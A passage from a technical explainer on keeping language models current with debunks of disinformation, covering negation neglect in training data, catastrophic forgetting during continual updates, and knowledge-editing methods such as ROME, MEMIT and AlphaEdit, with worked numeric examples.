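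The numbers don't fully support that conclusion, because fact-checkers did not pick the fabrications at random. They prefer claims they can disprove, and a claim with clear evidence against it is easier for a model to reject even without the fact-check. A fabrication that is fact-checked may also prompt news reports and official denials, any of which could have taught the model that the claim is false. Older fabrications have had more time both to be checked and to enter the training data. The echoed vocabulary is better evidence of a direct effect, but it could come from news articles that quote the fact-check.

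The comparison also rests on only 63 fabrications, even though there are 2,268 responses. Roughly 19 of the 63 were debunked, since rates of 93% and 76% average 81% only if about 29% of the responses concern debunked fabrications. If responses about the same fabrication tended to agree, the 17-point gap would be only about twice its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation but could not be dismissed.

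A stronger test would ask two versions of a model about the same fabrications, one version trained before the fact-checks appeared and one trained after. Newer models may be better at rejecting fabrications in general, so researchers would subtract the improvement on fabrications that nobody had fact-checked. Full Fact's before-and-after questions are weak evidence about training because they were put to live chatbots, some of which cited the new articles.

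There is also some evidence that models can retain little of a fact-check from training. Without added evidence, the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested were poor at reproducing PolitiFact's ratings, although many of the articles had been online for years. Choosing among six ratings is harder than rejecting a fabrication, so this result doesn't contradict the audit, but it makes it less likely that a model reliably retains any one article.

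### How both findings can be true

Models trained on the labelled documents learned a false story despite the warnings. Models seem to do better when they learn from web text about claims that fact-checkers have debunked. Three differences between the two kinds of training data could explain this.

Phrasing probably matters most. The experimental documents tell the false story at length and deny it in separate sentences, while fact-checkers often deny it in the headline. Gwara Media's headline on the French story began "No, over 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers didn't desert", and a check on Joe Biden's place on the ballot stated that the deadline "has not passed in Wisconsin". Both put the denial in the same sentence as the claim, which is the format that worked. But PolitiFact's article about the nine states opened its headline with "Post says there are 9 states" and left the verdict for later,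 which is closer to the format that failed.

Fact-checks on the web also appear alongside accounts of what really happened. Training data about the monastery fire would include reports of the Russian attack that never mention a Patriot missile. In the example about the 100 metres, such reports make the difference between model A and model B. Mayne and colleagues saw something similar in an informal run. When half the documents asserted a claim and the other half denied it within the sentence, belief in the more egregious claims was near zero by the end. They have not published a figure for plausible claims. A debunk that only denies the claim, such as the French one, also has fewer true reports to support it.

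The third difference is variety. Web training mixes a claim with trillions of words on other subjects, whereas each experimental model was trained intensively on one claim. But adding unrelated text does not seem to be enough, because the standard recipe of Slocum and colleagues included one ordinary web page for every generated document, and models still adopted plausible claims despite the notices. A model might instead need training on many different labeled claims, along with evidence of what the labels imply.

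Sutradhar and Roger show that this kind of general learning is possible. When tested on facts outside its training data, their model acted on the content of the tag without citing it as a source in 65% of responses after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the untrained model. But their tag marked facts to be accepted, and nobody has shown that a model can learn a "false" label in the same way. Mayne and colleagues tried this on a small scale and got mixed or negative results.

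Both findings may hold for the same model and the same claim. The retracted papers suggest that a model could reject a fabrication when asked about it directly but still rely on it when answering other questions. An audit that asked only direct questions would count that as a success, but the 50 questions in the negation neglect tests were broader. How firmly a model holds to a trained answer under pressure is a separate problem.

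Negation neglect gives no reason to think that fact-checkers harm future models by publishing, and the audit gives some reason to think they help. The audit gives much weaker support for fine-tuning a model on a month's unedited fact-checks, because that would keep the articles' original wording and leave out most of the surrounding reports.

### Rewriting a fact-check for training

A typical fact-check tells readers what is circulating before it gives a verdict. This invented paragraph does so for the French story:

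> More than 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers sent to France for treatment have left their hospitals and are living in the country illegally, according to posts on Telegram. An investigation by *Le Point* uncovered the desertions. A video with the magazine's logo shows that every third serviceman sent to France in 2025 stayed there. This story is false.

A person who reads to the end will understand it. For next-word training, three of the four sentences teach the story, and the last one teaches the model to expect a verdict. The evidence favours something closer to this:

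> *Le Point* never reported that Ukrainian soldiers had deserted from French hospitals, and it did not make the video that carries its logo. According to Ukraine's health ministry, France treated 239 Ukrainian soldiers and civilians in four years, far too few for the 20,000 desertions that pro-Russian Telegram channels claimed in April 2026. Gwara Media exposed the story as a fabrication on 24 April.

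In the second version, no sentence asserts the false story when read alone. A maintainer can apply this rule easily, and a second model could check it sentence by sentence. The paragraph also gives the model a true fact to learn, the ministry's figure, and states that France does treat wounded Ukrainians, so the model is less likely to deny that as well. The source and date are in the same sentences as the findings they support, because a separate line at the end could be lost in the same way as a label.

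The monastery case is easier, because most of the documents can describe what happened without mentioning the Patriot missile. A sentence such as "Ukraine's Security Service found parts of a Russian Geran-2 drone at the cathedral" teaches the model the replacement claim and its source. Some documents still have to deny the Patriot claim explicitly, or the model may learn about the drone but be unable to tell a user why the Russian account is wrong.

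Fine-tuning on one debunking paragraph would not be enough. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each claim and found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of the same text. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with one model and $16 with a cheaper one. Keeping the wording safe in every document is a bigger obstacle than the cost, because a model asked to write a lively news article about a hoax may well retell the hoax. Training on so much text about one subject can also make a model bring it up in unrelated answers, though mixing in ordinary web pages reduces this. The training may also make the model lose other knowledge.

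The evidence for putting a denial in the same sentence as the claim comes from only two claims, and nobody has tested the rewritten paragraph. A maintainer should therefore test it on a copy of the model first, using leading questions and incomplete sentences as well as neutral questions. In answer to open questions, one model denied that Holloway was a dentist, and it repeated the claim only when it had a blank to fill in. Asking the model to complete "The Ukrainian soldiers treated in France later…" would be a similar test.

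## How much does a model forget when it is trained in small updates?

Training a model on new facts can damage facts it already had, because the same weights store both. McCloskey and Cohen described a severe form of this loss, called catastrophic forgetting, in small neural networks in 1989. How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training data. In a September 2026 study, models that continued training on billions of words of recent web text lost little overall. Models trained on short lists of new facts, which are more like a daily batch of debunks, have often lost a lot.

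### How one training step changes an old answer

For each training example, the software computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves every weight slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move. The same step changes the loss on every other example too, by roughly:

change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

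Here g_old and g_new are the gradients of the old and new examples, and the dot means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. If the gradients point broadly the same way, the step also improves the old answer, but if they oppose each other, the old loss rises and the model starts to forget.

Suppose a model has only two weights. An old training example, which says that Ukraine uses Patriot missiles, has the gradient (1, 2). A new one, which says that a Russian drone, not a Patriot, struck the Kyiv cathedral, has the gradient (2, −2). Their dot product is 1 × 2 + 2 × (−2) = −2, so training on the new example with a learning rate of 0.05 raises the loss on the old one by 0.10. That would cut the probability of the correct answer to the old example from 0.80 to about 0.72. The first row of this table shows that step, and the others show three ways to limit the damage.

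| Training step | Change in new loss | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|
| New example only | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Half the learning rate | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Old example added to the same step | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Conflicting part of the new gradient removed | −0.36 | 0 |

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) derives the formula and the method in the last row. The method protects only old examples whose gradients resemble ones the developer has stored, and no developer can store gradients for everything a language model has learned.

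The formula holds for one small step. Gradients change over a whole run, so *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) sums the dot products across steps and includes a second term that grows with the square of the learning rate. This second term helps explain why low learning rates reduce forgetting. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the forgetting predicted by the simple formula unchanged, but halves the second term.

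Ordinary news may conflict with old knowledge less than expected. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) found that data arriving in time order tended not to produce opposing gradients, whereas data that jumped between unrelated groups did. Surprising material, such as a debunk full of names the model has never seen, carries more risk because its loss starts high. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved that the main term in an upper bound on forgetting per step is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss.

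### Replay, lower learning rates and LoRA

Replay means mixing old material into the new training data, as in the third row of the table. This is difficult with open-weight models because their developers rarely release the original data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had the model generate a substitute. They gave Llama 3.2 1B only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling web pages. They then penalised any change in the model's predictions on that text. With this penalty, the model learned a hardware description language and kept almost all of its scores on general knowledge tests.

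Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. After Marek and colleagues trained one very small model on 17,000 tokens per weight, it could improve its Spanish only by losing English. A model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without that loss. The smallest commercial models tend to get the most training for their size, so they may be the hardest to update.

A lower learning rate reduces forgetting, but a rate ten times lower needs about ten times as many steps. Large runs usually adjust the learning rate and also mix in old text. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a recipe that raises the learning rate again from its low final value and adds a small share of old text. On models with 405 million and 10 billion weights, this recipe caused a nearly negligible performance loss on the original data.

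LoRA reduces forgetting in some tests but not in others. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models scored 0.617 on their earlier abilities after LoRA training on code and 0.545 after full training, but the two methods scored almost the same after training on mathematics. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA could cause more forgetting than full training at high learning rates. Marek and colleagues also found that models learned less and forgot more with LoRA in a test on mathematical text. The more dependable reason to use LoRA is that the developer can remove the small correction it adds and restore the old model.

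### Six models and sixteen months of web pages

Öncel and colleagues ran the September 2026 study on six open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They continued pretraining each model on educational web pages collected after its cutoff. The pages ran from March 2024 to June 2025 for five models and started in mid-August 2024 for Gemma. The main dataset held 6 billion tokens. They then tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, generated from daily news, about events before and after each model's cutoff.

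| Model | Earlier training tokens per weight | Macro F1, after cutoff | Macro F1, before cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 555 | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,870 | +0.02 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +0.07 | +0.04 |
| OLMo2-1B | 2,740 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,800 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7,260 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On average, macro F1 rose by 0.043 on questions from after the cutoff and by 0.027 on earlier ones. Average accuracy on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its starting point for every model. The OLMo2 family, which had gained the most on news, had the largest loss on a single test, about 0.06 on common-sense questions.

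The reported gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers tried several learning rates for most models and reported the best result. But three Qwen3 models also improved on both sets of questions without this search.

I find a different result more troubling for anyone who wants to teach a model a specific debunk.

 

Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions from pages published after the training data ended. The training pages could not have covered the events in these questions, yet five of the six models improved, and the average gain was 0.028. Much of the 0.043 gain may therefore come from greater familiarity with recent topics, or from handling such questions better, rather than from learning particular events.

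### What the averages hide

OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of true-or-false questions from after the cutoff and from right to wrong on 13.1%, a net gain of only 12.2 points. (Elsewhere the paper reports that the model's accuracy rose from 54% to 63%, a gain of 9 points, and doesn't explain the difference.) Across 191 trained versions of the models, those that gained more correct answers also lost more, at a rate of about 0.6 lost for each extra one gained.

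Not every lost answer was knowledge. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that two programs guessing at random on true-or-false questions would show 25% of answers going from right to wrong. They estimate the share due to guessing, which for two options is:

expected losses from guessing = (1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after)

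For OLMo2-7B, the formula gives an expected loss from guessing of 0.46 × 0.37, or 17%. The model lost 13.1%, so guessing could account for all of it. But the formula assumes that the model guesses afresh after training, and a slightly changed model will repeat many of its old guesses, so some of the loss may still be real forgetting. Questions from before the cutoff are a better test of forgetting because the model had a chance to learn those answers. It lost 9.3% of them, again less than expected from guessing.

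An average is still a poor guide for a maintainer because, as Harmon and colleagues put it, knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. A maintainer would do better to keep a fixed list of questions whose answers must not change and ask each one in several wordings, which helps to distinguish knowledge the model has lost from answers it previously got right by chance.

### Old pages that kept coming back

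Öncel and colleagues attribute the lack of forgetting mainly to their data. Common Crawl, the web archive behind the dataset, visits many of the same addresses repeatedly. Only 30–40% of the addresses in the new crawls had never appeared before, and the dataset's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. A page from 2021 about an earlier election could turn up again in 2025. Training would then include its gradient, as in the replay row of the two-weight example, although nobody had added replay on purpose.

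This can't be the whole explanation, because Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, also kept pages that recurred between crawls, and their models still forgot older crawls badly. They trained a model on the crawl from May 2013 and then updated it with 113 later ones, up to July 2024. Without deliberate replay, its average loss on earlier months was 0.082 higher than that of a model trained from scratch on everything. The gap disappeared when half of each update was old text and the learning rate declined from one update to the next. This method also used 2.6 times less computing than retraining from scratch every two years.

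The two studies differ in length and in what they measured. The web has far more time to change over eleven years of updates than over sixteen months, and loss on whole pages also reflects style and formatting. Li and colleagues' models held up fairly well on Wikipedia facts that had stayed the same, even without replay. Recurring pages probably protect facts that people keep publishing and do less for facts that have dropped off the web.

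Replay can work against debunking, because old pages may contain the false claim. Li and colleagues found that replay hurt performance on fast-changing software documentation, where older material was out of date or irrelevant. A maintainer should therefore remove old pages that present a debunked claim as true before replaying the rest.

### Short lists of facts do more damage

Older studies mostly reported heavier forgetting than Öncel and colleagues did. Harmon and colleagues list one in which models lost about 10 points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, after fine-tuning on a series of tasks. In their own comparison of nearly 30 combinations of model and training, they found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Some of the apparent losses were actually failures to follow instructions. For example, a coding model answered a question about a US president and then went on to write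 program code.

Training on narrow data still causes severe forgetting in recent work. Prashant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on facts about 200 invented authors, without replay, and measured how much its average score changed on four general tests.

| Method | Accuracy on new facts | Change on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.5% | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
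| Low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 points |
| Learning rate adapted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

The last method lowers the learning rate when the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. Standard fine-tuning also lowered the model's score by 13.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, compared with 2.6 points when the learning rate was adapted this way. Adding new facts carelessly could therefore make a model worse at rejecting falsehoods it already rejected.

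Learning facts one after another is harder still. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion weights (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2025). Its score on a separate set of questions fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. The score fell by only 11% in a model with a built-in memory of a million slots. Each training step changed only the few hundred slots that the new fact used much more than ordinary text did. Few deployed models have such a memory, although *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds one to already trained models.

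In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a stream of debunks. They trained Qwen3-4B on 20 invented facts one at a time, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. When they trained each fact as a repeated statement, the final model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first 19 facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%.

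How well the model remembered a fact depended on how the researchers trained it on later ones. In a separate test with ten later facts, the model gave the first fact correctly in 44–48% of answers if the later facts came as varied examples, and in 8–9% if they came as repeated statements. The wording of the first fact made no clear difference. The model also retained traces of some facts it could no longer answer questions about. Among facts it failed on completely, it typically kept 69% of the increase in the original statement's probability from training, and most of its wrong answers contained material from a later fact. A model updated this way might answer a question about the monastery with details from the next day's debunk.

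Even with the varied examples, accuracy on a set of 100 general questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3% over the 20 updates. The model's accuracy in using a new fact placed in its context also fell, from 83.3% to 73.9%, so frequent weight updates could weaken retrieval as well. The invented facts mostly contradicted what the model knew, which may make these results worse than they would be for recent claims.

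Larger batches don't prevent forgetting. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model learned four sets of 500 facts in turn and kept 31% of its recall of the first set. Each set left less room for the next, and at that rate the model would use up 90% of its capacity within twelve updates. The limit comes partly from the method, which confines all changes to a bounded space.

### Hardware, training time and post-training

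Öncel and colleagues trained each model on one machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors but don't report how long it took. A common estimate of the number of operations is 6 × weights × tokens, or about 2.9 × 10²⁰ for Llama 3.1 8B and 6 billion tokens. At an assumed but plausible 400 trillion operations a second per processor, the run would take about 25 hours. Results levelled off within the first third of training in the two models they checked, so eight hours might be enough. LoRA used less memory than full training but took about as long, and it needed a fairly large correction to learn as much.

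Training on a larger, broader set of 40 billion tokens helped only one of three models, and only slightly. Repeated rounds of updates did no obvious harm. Over three six-month rounds, Llama 3.2 3B's score on questions from before the cutoff went from 0.536 to 0.535, and the final model performed about as well as one trained on all the data at once.

These runs updated base models, which still need post-training to become assistants. After fine-tuning on example answers, OLMo2-7B got 53% of the news questions right with the update and 48% without it. A further stage, which trains the model to prefer the better of two answers, slightly raised the updated OLMo2-7B's score but reduced Llama 3.1 8B's gain. A developer who uses this method therefore has to repeat post-training and safety testing for every update, which may take longer than the update.

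### A daily update on a few dozen debunks

Nobody in these studies trained a model on a day's fact-checks. One option is to add them to a broad training run like that of Öncel and colleagues, whose 6 billion tokens cover about 480 days, or 12.5 million tokens a day. Thirty fact-checks of 1,000 tokens each would make up about 0.24% of a day's tokens. The rest of the text would protect the model's other knowledge, but the model might barely learn the fact-checks.

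Training on the debunks alone, with 24 short examples for each of 30 debunks, would take seconds on the same machine. The model would probably learn many of them, but it might also suffer the losses that O'Neill and colleagues measured after only 20 facts. Generating the documents for the heavier method of Slocum and colleagues would cost between $480 and $2,400 a day. In either case, the training text would have to be worded to avoid negation neglect.

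A compromise would be to start from the same original weights every day and train one new LoRA correction on all the debunks that still stand, mixed with replayed text. Later facts would then be less likely to overwrite earlier ones, and a maintainer could withdraw a debunk by leaving it out of the next day's training. The design is untested, and the list would grow to about 11,000 debunks in a year, far more than the 1,000 facts that caused so much forgetting in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

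If a developer instead keeps updating yesterday's model, small losses could go unnoticed. A model that lost 0.1% of its correct answers each day would lose about 31% of them in a year, but a daily test of 1,000 questions would rarely detect such a small change. The developer therefore needs to compare each version with the original model as well as with the previous day's. Much better evidence supports monthly updates with deliberate replay, but they arrive after most people have seen the claim.

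## How does knowledge editing change one claim inside the weights?

The best-known knowledge editing methods can install a new answer such as "a Russian drone", but they have no standard way to record that something never happened. Edits also damage the model as they accumulate, and later fine-tuning can remove them.

### Where a model looks up a fact

Editing methods split a fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the Space Needle is the subject, "is in" is the relation and Seattle is the object. Given a prompt with the subject and relation, the model should continue with the object, which is the only part an edit changes.

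Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights, retrieves the object of a factual statement. They ran 1,000 factual sentences through the model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right object from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. When that state was in a middle layer, at the last piece of the subject's name, the probability rose by 8.7 percentage points on average.

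Most of that effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which contains two matrices. The first produces a key, a list of numbers that represents the subject. The second, *W*, multiplies the key to produce a value, which holds information about the subject that later layers use to predict the object. This picture is simplified, and Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues (2025) note in *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* that it remains uncertain how reliably such tracing finds where a model stores a fact.

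### The ROME update, step by step

Meng, Bau and colleagues based an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this account. Before changing any weights, ROME computes a key *k* for the subject and a value *v* for the new fact. To get *k*, it puts each of 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name and averages the keys that the model computes. To get *v*, it searches for a value that would make the model predict the new object, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a…".

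ROME then solves for a new matrix *W′* that returns *v* for *k* and changes the stored facts as little as possible. The columns of the matrix *K* are the stored keys, and the columns of *V* are their values. A raised T means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped.

1. The method assumes that training chose *W* to minimise the squared error ‖*WK* − *V*‖². This implies *WC* = *VK*ᵀ, where *C* = *KK*ᵀ records how often and how strongly the stored keys use each direction. ROME estimates *C* from Wikipedia text.
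2. The new matrix must minimise the same error under the condition *W′k* = *v*. The standard method for such problems, Lagrange multipliers, gives *W′C* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*ᵀ, where Λ is a column of unknown numbers.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*W′* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*ᵀ, so *W′* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ.
4. Putting this into *W′k* = *v* gives Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*).

The change is one column multiplied by one row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix.

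Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. The sample text contains the key (1, 0), for Kyiv, four times and the key (0, 1), for cathedrals, once. *W* returns every key unchanged. The Kyiv cathedral has the key (1, 1), and the search found that the value (1, 3) would make the model answer "a Russian drone". In this table, semicolons separate matrix rows.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| *W* | [1 0; 0 1] |
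| *C* | [4 0; 0 1] |
| Missing part of the value, *v* − *Wk* | (0, 2) |
| *C*⁻¹*k* | (0.25, 1) |
| (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k* | 1.25 |
| Λ | (0, 1.6) |
| Change, Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ | [0 0; 0.4 1.6] |
| *W′* | [1 0; 0.4 2.6] |

The new matrix returns (1, 3) for the Kyiv cathedral, as intended. For Kyiv it returns (1, 0.4), a small error. For cathedrals it returns (0, 2.6), which is close enough to 3 that the model might name a Russian drone as the cause of a fire at any cathedral. ROME put most of the change on cathedrals because the sample text mentions them less often than Kyiv.

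Real keys have thousands of numbers, so they overlap less. Meng and colleagues tested ROME by making one edit at a time to GPT-2 XL, using CounterFact, a set of false facts they wrote for the test. After every edit, the model gave the new object a higher probability than the true one, and this held for 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects, the right answer had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. But an edit could also lead to other false details in the model's output. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model's output said that he had invented the first vaccine. A model edited to blame a drone for the monastery fire might likewise produce a false launch site for the drone.

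### Writing many facts and protecting the rest

ROME handles one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which calculates thousands of edits together:

change = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*K*₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, and *R* holds the differences between the desired values and the model's current ones. *C*₀ is *C* multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME enforces the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones.

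MEMIT also spreads the required change over several layers, six in the case of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The first layer supplies a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest. After 10,000 MEMIT edits from zsRE, a set of real questions and answers, GPT-J's accuracy was 96.7% on the edited questions and 89.7% on rewordings. After 10,000 ROME edits made in sequence, those figures were 21.0% and 19.6%.

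AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, puts a stricter limit on the damage. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix *K*₀ and finds the directions that those keys don't use, called the null space. A projection matrix *P* then removes every other direction from the edit. Because *PK*₀ = 0, adding the projected change Δ*P* leaves the protected values as they were:

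(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

Applying each method to the two-number example shows how they differ. For simplicity, the AlphaEdit row protects only the key for Kyiv and omits the method's penalty on large changes. The MEMIT row uses one layer and gives the old facts no extra weight.

| Method | Kyiv cathedral (target: 1, 3) | Kyiv | Cathedrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
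| ROME | (1, 3) | (1, 0.4) | (0, 2.6) |
| MEMIT | (1, 2.1) | (1, 0.2) | (0, 1.9) |
| AlphaEdit | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |

AlphaEdit leaves Kyiv exactly as it was by putting the whole change on cathedrals. If it protected both keys, it would have no direction left for writing the new fact. In a real model, almost every direction is used at least slightly, so AlphaEdit treats directions that the protected keys barely use as empty. This makes its guarantee approximate, and the guarantee covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the Wikipedia sample.

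### The drone fits the form and the denial does not

The monastery debunk divides naturally into a subject (the Dormition Cathedral), a relation ("was hit by") and an object ("a Russian Geran-2 drone"). A model trained before June 2026 has no earlier answer for what hit the cathedral, so the edit adds an answer rather than replacing one.

The choice of subject still matters because the key depends on it. If the subject is "the Dormition Cathedral", the edit may also affect questions about other events there. If it is "the fire at the Dormition Cathedral on 15 June 2026", the edit may not affect "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", which contains neither the name nor the date. MEMIT also allows only one object for each subject and relation. To keep Russia's version available, the editor would need to add a separate fact, such as that Russia's Defence Ministry blamed a Patriot missile.

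The claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France gives the editor no obvious object to write. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) defines two types of edit, one that replaces an existing object and one that adds a new object. Neither removes an object and leaves the slot empty. The editor could try one of these instead:

| Prompt | New object | Problem |
|---|---|---|
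| Ukrainian soldiers treated in France later… | returned to Ukraine | nobody has established this for all of them |
| The number who stayed illegally was… | zero | nobody has published the true number |
| The story about 20,000 deserters is… | a fabrication | true, but a question may treat the desertions as fact and never mention a "story" |
| The number of Ukrainians France treated in four years was… | 239 | true according to Ukraine's health ministry, but the model must work out that this rules out the claim |

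The first two edits would replace one unsupported claim with another. The third is the best of the four, but the editor would probably have to repeat it for many subjects, including "the deserters in France" and "the *Le Point* investigation". ROME edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's landmark, so even a true replacement may not correct the answer to every question about the claim.

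Writing the denial directly, as in "*Le Point* did not publish the investigation", doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested each edit with a question that reversed its meaning, either negating a fact the edit had stated or stating one it had negated. In both cases, the models still tended to answer with the object from the edit, which suggests that the edits had linked the subject to a word without storing the meaning of the sentence.

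ROME's design is a likely reason for this. These models process text from left to right, and ROME takes its key from the end of the subject's name. The key is the same for "The cathedral was hit by" and "The cathedral was not hit by" because "not" comes after the name. The edited layer therefore returns the same value for both, and ROME chose that value to make the model produce the object. Later layers could still take account of "not", but the edit doesn't ensure that they do.

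*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to write negated facts into models that had trouble judging negated statements. The edited models got slightly better at judging negated statements, but on one test they got worse at judging ordinary statements. Fine-tuning did better with denials placed inside the sentence, at least for the two claims researchers have tried.

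### Corrections kept outside the weights

Memory-based methods avoid the problem of the missing object by leaving the weights unchanged. Salehoof and colleagues describe several designs. SERAC stores corrections in a separate memory, and a classifier checks whether a question concerns one of them. If it does, a second model answers using the correction. IKE retrieves relevant examples and puts them in the prompt. GRACE stores replacement activations, which the software inserts when a question produces a similar internal state.

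A text memory can record that a claim is false. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (2024) describes a store in which a language model compares new documents with existing entries. If a document contradicts an entry, the software can mark the entry false and add the time, or rewrite it as a true statement. For the French claim, it could mark the entry false, with the date 24 April 2026, without inventing a replacement. A maintainer could reverse this later by editing the entry again.

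These designs resemble retrieval from a curated store of fact-checks and can fail in the same ways. If the classifier doesn't recognise a leading question as relevant, the correction has no effect. GRACE seems especially prone to this. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) reports a test in which GRACE left every unrelated zsRE answer unchanged but gave the new answer to only 27.1% of reworded questions, almost exactly the same rate as the unedited model.

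LightEdit, a method proposed by Jung and colleagues, uses a small model to select the relevant stored corrections and puts them in the prompt. It then suppresses the old answer by lowering the probability that the reply will begin with that answer's first token. The researchers tested it on Llama 3 8B and GPT-J. In their main comparison on CounterFact, LightEdit gave the new answer to 99.7% of the original questions and 81.4% of rewordings, and it left 97.8% of unrelated answers unchanged. AlphaEdit scored 71.4%, 64.1% and 53.3% on the same measures.

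Suppression could help with a falsehood that a model learned in training. It would do little for a claim that appeared after the cutoff, because the weights hold no old answer to suppress. Controlling only the first token also can't separate old and new answers that begin with the same word, such as "a Patriot missile" and "a Russian drone". The model would then have to rely entirely on the correction in the prompt.

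### After thousands of edits

A maintainer who adds 30 debunks a day, making one edit for each, would reach 2,000 edits in about ten weeks and 5,000 in five and a half months. If each debunk needed several edits to cover different subjects, the total would grow much faster.

Early methods worked poorly at this scale. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made up to 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, one at a time, and found that damage to similar facts grew steadily. Even so, MEMIT erased just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME did.

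Fang and colleagues compared the methods after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. On CounterFact, the model preferred the new object for 98.9% of facts with AlphaEdit, 65.7% with MEMIT and 64.4% with ROME. A model choosing at random would score 50%, because the test only compares the probabilities of two objects. AlphaEdit also affected other facts, and the share of similar subjects for which the model preferred the right answer fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

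*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. This table gives the percentage of edits for which each model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
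| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

All four models scored at chance level after 5,000 edits, yet GPT-J had almost fully recovered by 10,000. Suresh and Hariharan can't tell whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. A fault seems plausible, since GPT-J's scores on general language tests declined only gradually over the same edits. The damage to Llama 3 8B is more convincing because it also appears on other tests. Its score on the general knowledge exam MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on a test of when to refuse unsafe requests dropped sharply after about 5,000.

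AlphaEdit's performance also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits it scored 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2, which arrange or rescale their feed-forward layers differently. Suresh and Hariharan suggest these differences break the method's assumptions. Maintainers may therefore need to adjust an editing method before using it on a new model.

An edited model can also score well but give unusable answers. In the same study, edited models often wrote incoherent text even when they preferred the right object. Faulty text-generation code caused part of the problem, but the problem remained after the researchers replaced it.

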